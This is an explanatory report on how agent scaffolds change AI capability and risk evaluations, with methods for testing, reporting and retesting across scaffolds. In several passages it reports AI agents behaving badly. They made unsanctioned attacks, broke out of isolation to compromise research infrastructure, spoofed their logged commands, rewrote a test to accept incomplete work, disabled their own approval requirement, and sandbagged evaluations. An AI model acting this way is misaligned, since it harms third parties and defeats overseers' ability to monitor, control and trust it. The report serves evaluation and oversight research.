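A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore less relevant to an outsider who still has to get in than to a company's own AI agent, which already works inside the network. Whether such an agent would attack depends on its propensity to do so. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

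Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it. The median run lasted 15 hours, which might give a real team time to notice the intrusion and stop it. The test probably overstates the chance of a successful attack on a well-monitored company, but many organisations have nobody on watch overnight.

Other conditions made the test harder than reality or had mixed effects. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a technique or download a tool. In a different cyber exercise, AISI had allowed internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but less to search.

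GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not show that it lacks the ability. According to Thesis9, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Whether maximum elicitation exaggerates the risk

One objection to testing under the most favourable conditions is that few attackers have them. An expert team may spend weeks on a scaffold, with safeguards off and a large computing budget, while a typical criminal has ordinary access and limited patience. A developer who acts on the expert team's score may delay a useful model or keep it from people who defend networks. OpenAI similarly describes the configurations used in earlier AISI tests as unlike ordinary deployment. In those tests, the institute disabled cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect hacking requests, to measure underlying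 capability.

Permissive tests can also cause harm. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for a routine cyber evaluation, during which they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The main reply is that attackers keep improving their scaffolds after the test. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. An attacker also doesn't need an expert team if a strong model can build the scaffold. Every model-built scaffold in Qian and colleagues' experiments helped GPT-5.4-mini, and the builders typically needed only about five trial runs on the sample questions. A scaffold's best score on the samples had a correlation of 0.96 with its score on the full test, so an attacker could build several and tell which to keep.

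That evidence is limited because the builders could check their scaffolds against correct answers. An attacker who writes malware can get similar feedback by running it against a copy of the target. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need slow and dangerous laboratory work to learn whether a step had succeeded. Later scaffolds are therefore likely to add more to cyber risk than to biological risk.

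Scaffolds may add little to a model that is already strong at the task. The scaffolds that models built for Gemini 3.5 Flash lowered its average accuracy on two of the four benchmarks, from 0.82 to 0.77 and from 0.98 to 0.96. An attacker who noticed this would use the model without the scaffolds.

The reply is convincing when applied to people who hold the weights and to customers who can build around the interface. It does not justify using a score measured without safeguards as an estimate of the risk from every customer. To estimate that risk, a developer also needs a test in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards as deployed.

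### Whether the error is systematic

Testing a model in a poor scaffold systematically understates the most that an attacker could achieve with it. No scaffold can beat the best one available, so a fair test in any single scaffold either matches that maximum or falls short of it. Averaging over many tests doesn't remove the error, because there are no overestimates to offset the underestimates.

The size of the error is unpredictable. It was about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repair, while METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general-purpose scaffolds. Adding the same number of points to every score would therefore be wrong for most models.

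An evaluation can overstate risk when the model cheats, the scaffold contains solutions, the test has no defenders, or real attackers could not remove the safeguards. It can also overstate risk when testers try many scaffolds and report only the best score. If ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50% and testers run each on 100 separate tasks, the best score will average about 58% by chance.

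In the threshold example, bare tests miss weak models and structured tests miss strong ones, but this pattern is also only a possibility. Bare tests can miss strong models too, as with Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions, where adding structure raised the score by 14 to 28 points. Ordinary planning scaffolds have rarely made strong models look clearly weaker, but restrictive safety scaffolds often have, and by enough to put a strong model on the wrong side of a threshold.

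## How evaluators can test and report across scaffolds

The right scaffold for a test depends on who could cause the harm and how much of the scaffold they control, so no single score serves every purpose. An evaluator can cover the main cases by running each model on the same tasks in a bare loop, in the best scaffold available, and in the safety scaffold that users will have.

### What each score is for

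Zhu and colleagues recommend deciding before the test whether the candidate is a model inside a reference scaffold or a complete agent. Whatever belongs to the candidate may differ between candidates, but everything else has to stay fixed or vary only in ways the evaluator declared in advance.

An evaluator can compare models by running them all in the same scaffold. Zhu and colleagues liken this to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings because the airflow is the same, but learn little about how either wing performs in other conditions. Repeating the comparison in a second scaffold shows whether the ranking depends on the first scaffold.

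To estimate the most that a model can do, the evaluator tries several scaffolds for each model and uses the best. To assess a deployment, the evaluator uses the scaffold that will run in practice, with its real permissions and monitors. The choice of scaffold can greatly change how an agent behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their assigned task. That rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research scaffold with the production scaffold and system prompt. The figure applies only to that evaluation, and it does not show that the company's internal research runs were safe, because they lacked the production safeguards. In July 2026, during such runs, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and other organisations'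 systems.

### The procedure

1. Name the threat. Write down who could cause the harm, what they can add to the scaffold or remove from it, and what score would change a decision.
2. Divide the tasks into a selection set and a test set. Nobody who works on the scaffolds should see the test set.
3. Prepare the scaffolds. Use the deployed scaffold exactly as it ships. To find the best one, try several on the selection set, with the same effort for each model. During the search, switch off only the safeguards that the attacker could remove.
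4. Fix the tools, budget, test environment and scoring rule.
5. Run every model in every scaffold on the test set.
6. Read logs from each combination, including successful runs. Repair any faults and rerun every combination that they could have affected.
7. Report every score, the best score for each model, and the scaffold-model interaction, with their uncertainty and a description of each scaffold.

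### Holding tools and budget fixed

If a planning scaffold has a better search tool than the bare loop, the test can't separate the value of the plan from the value of the tool. This happened on GAIA. The best available scaffold will often have extra tools, and an attacker would use them too. The evaluator can then also test a bare loop with the same tools to find out how much of the gain comes from the scaffold's structure.

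The budget should cover every model call, including those of planners, reviewers and retries. Even a fair budget favours some scaffolds, because a tight limit hurts those with high overhead, while a loose one helps those that keep trying. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in tokens. Testing at two or more budgets shows whether a scaffold's advantage holds when an attacker has a larger budget.

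Evaluators can easily miss some differences between test conditions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can reject a request before the model generates anything, and a simple scoring program will record the rejection as a failed task. Providers also accept different tool definitions. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field of a tool call, while Gemini supports only some of the usual field types, so an evaluator may have to restrict a tool's definition for one model. An open model can give different outputs in different serving software, even with identical weights and inputs. Live web search results change from day to day, so *BrowseComp-Plus* replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents.

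### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators first decide what question they want to use the logs to answer, because the question determines which errors matter. To find out whether an agent ever deletes a database, the evaluator needs a search that finds every case, and can discard false alarms by hand. To estimate how much a behaviour lowers the success rate, the evaluator has to control both missed cases and false alarms.

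The logs must contain the agent's full instructions, its actions and the outcome. The evaluator reads some examples, writes a rule for classifying the behaviour, and compares the resulting labels with human judgments on logs that weren't used to write the rule. A language model can then apply the rule to the remaining logs. Finally, the evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If cheating occurs almost entirely in failed runs, for example, it has barely inflated the score.

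In their study of airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. They gave two language models the prompt, log, submitted answer and expected answer, but withheld the grade, and asked whether the answer deserved to pass. They then checked each question by hand. Because this search mostly finds faults that lower scores, evaluators should also check a random sample of successes from every scaffold.

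Repairs can also introduce bias. If an evaluator investigates only the disappointing scores, those scores will rise, while faults behind the other scores will go uncorrected. Only faults in the test justify a rerun, not the model's mistakes.

Evaluators can also use logs to find behavior that the completion rate doesn't measure. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often an insistent simulated customer talked an agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The evaluator should therefore report both raw completion and rule-compliant completion for the deployed scaffold.

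The agent must not be able to alter the log. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of OpenAI's July incident. The investigators found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale.

### Choosing the best scaffold without inflating its score

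When an evaluator tries several scaffolds and reports the highest score, that score usually reflects luck as well as the scaffold's quality. The table shows how much luck inflates the reported score on average, in percentage points, when every scaffold has a true success rate of 50% and runs on its own set of tasks.

| Scaffolds tried | 50 tasks each | 100 tasks each | 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
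| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The inflation is smaller when all the scaffolds run on the same tasks, because an easy batch then raises every score alike. It is also smaller when one scaffold is clearly better than the others, because it would win without luck.

Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on the selection set and measuring it on the test set. The winner's luck on the selection tasks doesn't carry over, so its test score is an unbiased estimate of its performance. This can also save money. Trying ten scaffolds on 100 selection tasks and running the winner on 350 test tasks takes 1,350 runs, compared with 3,500 for running all ten on the test set.

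Results on the selection set may still lead the evaluator to choose the wrong scaffold, and the test score will then be somewhat lower than the best of the ten would have achieved. A larger selection set makes this less likely. The evaluator should also keep related tasks in the same set, because if two bugs come from the same program, a prompt tuned on one may reveal the other.

Evaluators have to do all tuning on the selection set. An engineer who reads a failed test run and adds a hint to the prompt has turned that test task into a selection task.

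### How many tasks the comparison needs

The interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines four scores, and each adds noise. If each score comes from *n* independent runs with a 50% success rate, its variance is 0.25/*n*. The four variances sum to 1/*n*, so the standard error of the interaction is 1/√*n*.

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 15 points with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The interaction then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives

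*n* = (2.80 / 0.15)² ≈ 350 tasks per cell,

where a cell is one model in one scaffold. The four cells need about 1,400 runs. Detecting a 15-point effect of the scaffold on one model takes about 175 tasks per cell, because only two scores are involved.

This calculation assumes that each cell has its own tasks. If all four cells use the same tasks, the evaluator can calculate the interaction separately for each task and average the results. A task that is too hard for both models in both scaffolds then contributes exactly zero, whereas with separate tasks it would lower the score of whichever cell happened to receive it. If the outcomes in any two cells have a correlation of ρ across tasks, the number of tasks falls to

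*n* (paired) = *n* (independent) × (1 − ρ).

For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 80% success rate in every cell, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. The correlation is then 0.36, and pairing reduces the requirement by about a third.

| Interaction to detect | Tasks per cell, independent | Tasks per cell, paired (ρ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 780 | 500 |
| 15 points | 350 | 220 |
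| 20 points | 200 | 130 |
| 30 points | 90 | 60 |

Many published comparisons are smaller than this. Soteria's airline test had 50 tasks, so the standard error of an interaction could be as high as 14 points. The 12-point difference between the gains of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini could easily be chance. On the 114 retail tasks, the standard error was at most about 9 points, so the 29-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

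Running each task several times also reduces noise. In the example with easy and hard tasks, three runs of 75 tasks in each cell would be as precise as one run of about 220 if the scaffold had the same effect on every task. But a plan helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and repeating the same 75 doesn't show how the plan would affect other tasks. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeats when both are available.

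### Reporting every cell

The following results are invented, with 350 test tasks per cell.

| Model | Bare loop | Best scaffold | Deployed safety scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 34% | 52% | 30% |
| Strong | 62% | 71% | 41% |

Each column compares the models. The strong model leads by 28 points in the bare loop and by 11 in the safety scaffold. For the risk from stolen weights, the relevant figures are 52% and 71%, or higher if the thief can also train the model further. The last column applies to users who can neither add to the safety scaffold nor get around it.

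Moving from the bare loop to the best scaffold raises the weak model's score by 18 points and the strong model's by 9, so the interaction (the strong model's change minus the weak model's) is −9. Moving to the safety scaffold instead lowers the weak model's score by 4 points and the strong model's by 21, an interaction of −17. Without a correction for pairing, each interaction has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Only the second interval excludes zero, so the data support the conclusion that the safety scaffold hurts the strong model more, but do not settle whether the best scaffold helps the weak model more.

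The evaluator should report both the interactions and the best scores, because the interactions alone would not show that the strong model gained from the best scaffold, and the best scores alone would not show how much the safety scaffold lowered performance. The evaluator should also state how many scaffolds were tried for each model and how long that work took, since a 9-point gain after an afternoon leaves more room for improvement than the same gain after a month.

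### Safety margins and retesting

A test score reflects the scaffolds available at the time. A safety margin allows for both sampling error and the better scaffolds people will build before the next test.

Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% as dangerous, and a model scores 41% on 350 tasks with the best scaffold. Allowing for sampling error, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the true score is about 45%. If new scaffolds have been adding 4 points every six months on similar tasks, the same model could go from there to 49% in six months and 53% in a year. The developer then has to retest within six months or start treating the model as dangerous.

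Evaluators should estimate the 4 points by rerunning one fixed model in newer scaffolds, because comparing successive models would also include gains from training. Past improvements may not predict future ones. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests, known as sandbagging, needs a different correction. When sandbagging is suspected, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes it or setting a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

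A fixed schedule is not enough, because a much better scaffold can appear at any time. The following events should each prompt a new test:

- A new scaffold beats the evaluator's best one on the selection tasks.
- The developer gives the deployed agent new tools, memory or permissions, or relaxes a monitor.
- The developer releases the weights or lets customers train the model.
- Prices fall enough for the expected attacker to afford a much larger budget.
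- A log review finds a fault that could have changed the result.

OpenAI's framework applies again when a significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights, makes the earlier report inapplicable. For scaffolds that other people build, it commits the company only to monitoring new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". Outsiders could more easily check a rule with a numerical threshold, such as retesting whenever a new scaffold gains five points on the selection tasks.

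### What a scaffold record should contain

A second team can repeat a test only if it knows what scaffold the model ran in. In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a specification with 15 mandatory fields. Twelve describe a release of the scaffold: its name, its version, the model in each role, the eight components from orchestration to runtime management, and the parts that may change after release. The other three describe a single run: the starting configuration, any material changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome.

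The fields require operating details. For example, the runtime field in an illustrative entry for Claude Code records that shell commands time out after 120 seconds by default and that users can raise the limit to 600 seconds. Such a limit can determine whether a long computation finishes. The tools field must list the tools that were switched on, because compatibility with a tool standard does not show which actions the agent could take.

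Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxing from permissions because they fail in different ways. An agent can stay inside an intact sandbox and still delete a file without permission. If it escapes the sandbox, no approval rule can contain it. A report that mentions only a "security layer" doesn't identify which of these protections the agent had.

The record of changes matters because some agents can edit their own scaffolds. In an example from the proposal, an agent rewrites a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Each change may look minor. The record should give the old and new settings for each change, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

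An agent that can disable an approval might also omit that change from the record. The record therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot write, and an auditor has to compare it with independent observations of the system. Claude Code does not yet produce the three run-level records by itself, though evaluators can partly reconstruct them from its logs. The eight components come mainly from experience with coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat the claim that these components fit other kinds of work as a hypothesis.

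Companies may object to revealing how their scaffolds work. The proposal lets the public record omit source code and private prompts, as long as the company keeps them for authorised auditors. For a capability evaluation, the record also needs the task set, the budget, the scoring rule and the elicitation effort, which are not part of the scaffold.

### What current frameworks and laws require

OpenAI has the most specific rules about scaffolds among the developers. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and the highest-capability settings, and for further training of the model if the company plans to release the weights. It doesn't require a test in a bare loop, a separate score in the deployed scaffold, or an estimate of the interaction between model and scaffold.

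This version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate framework for Californian and European rules, it described this version as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. OpenAI still applied the existing threshold on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack "with the right tools and access", a phrase that makes the scaffold part of the threshold.

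Anthropic has moved from numerical rules to general ones. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and informally estimate future gains. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

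The numerical rules had also been hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a review of the policy's first year that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has no specific requirements for elicitation or scaffolds. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publishing a risk report with its evaluation results every three to six months. In some cases outside experts must review the report and could criticise a weak scaffold, but the policy does not require them to look for one. Anthropic's argument that methods go out of date is a good reason not to prescribe a particular scaffold,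 but a weaker reason not to disclose which scaffolds the company used.

As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests in more than one scaffold, because it requires elicitation to match both potential misusers and the expected use. But it does not require evaluators to run the same tasks in each scaffold, which they need to do to calculate the interaction.

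Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper calls for testers to match a motivated attacker's effort. METR's 2024 guidelines help testers tell real failures from spurious ones. The UK's AI Security Institute adapts its test conditions to the question it is trying to answer. None of the three calls for running the same tasks with a bare loop, the best scaffold and the deployed scaffold.

Laws deal with documentation more than elicitation. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how the components fit together and how they tested the system, and to log events automatically. Colorado, California and South Korea have narrower duties for the systems they cover. Gertler and colleagues found no enacted law that requires a common scaffold record. They expect pressure to disclose to come from leaderboards and large buyers, which can require disclosure before accepting an entry or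 making a purchase.

### The cost of testing and the number of possible scaffolds

Testing two models in three scaffolds on 350 tasks takes 2,100 runs, not counting any search for the best scaffold. Those runs would cost about $1,300 at $0.64 each, the average for Claude Opus 4.6 on Soteria's retail tasks. They would cost about $350,000 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, though nobody has 350 such networks to test on.

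An evaluator who only has to decide whether a model crosses a threshold can often stop early. If the model exceeds the threshold in the bare loop, its maximum across scaffolds does too, so a long search for the best scaffold is unnecessary. If the model stays far below the threshold even with the best scaffold without safeguards, testing the safety scaffold adds little to the assessment of misuse, although the developer still has to test how the deployed agent behaves. The full set of cells is worth testing when a score lies near the threshold or when someone wants to claim that a scaffold suits one model better than another.

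When tests are expensive, an evaluator who can run only ten long tasks can't measure an interaction, but can still learn whether the model ever succeeds, how far it gets and what stops it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a close reading of a few logs is more useful than additional runs. It is also cheaper, since the judging model reads each log only a few times, while the agent has to process its growing history at every step.

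The number of possible scaffolds is unlimited, so evaluators cannot prove that they have found the best one. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes a way to search more of them. It places each agent on a map of behaviour and measures how far adding one component, such as a replanning step, moves a given model. It then predicts the effect of a combination of components by adding their separate movements. With 12 models and 12 configurations of each, evaluators can measure five configurations per model and predict the other seven, so they measure 60 agents instead of 144.

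The addition is valid only if the components don't interfere with one another, and the stacked defences around Gemini 2.5 Flash did interfere. A position on the map also doesn't give a success rate. Evaluators can use these predictions to choose which combinations to test, but they still need to run the tests.

An evaluator needs to cover only the scaffolds that the expected attacker could plausibly find or build before the next test. A practical search starts with the strongest public scaffolds, varies their planning, tools, memory and checks, and uses a capable model to propose improvements. It stops when several new attempts in a row fail to raise the score on the selection tasks. The resulting score is still a lower bound on the model's capability, and it needs a larger safety margin if the search stopped while scores were still rising.
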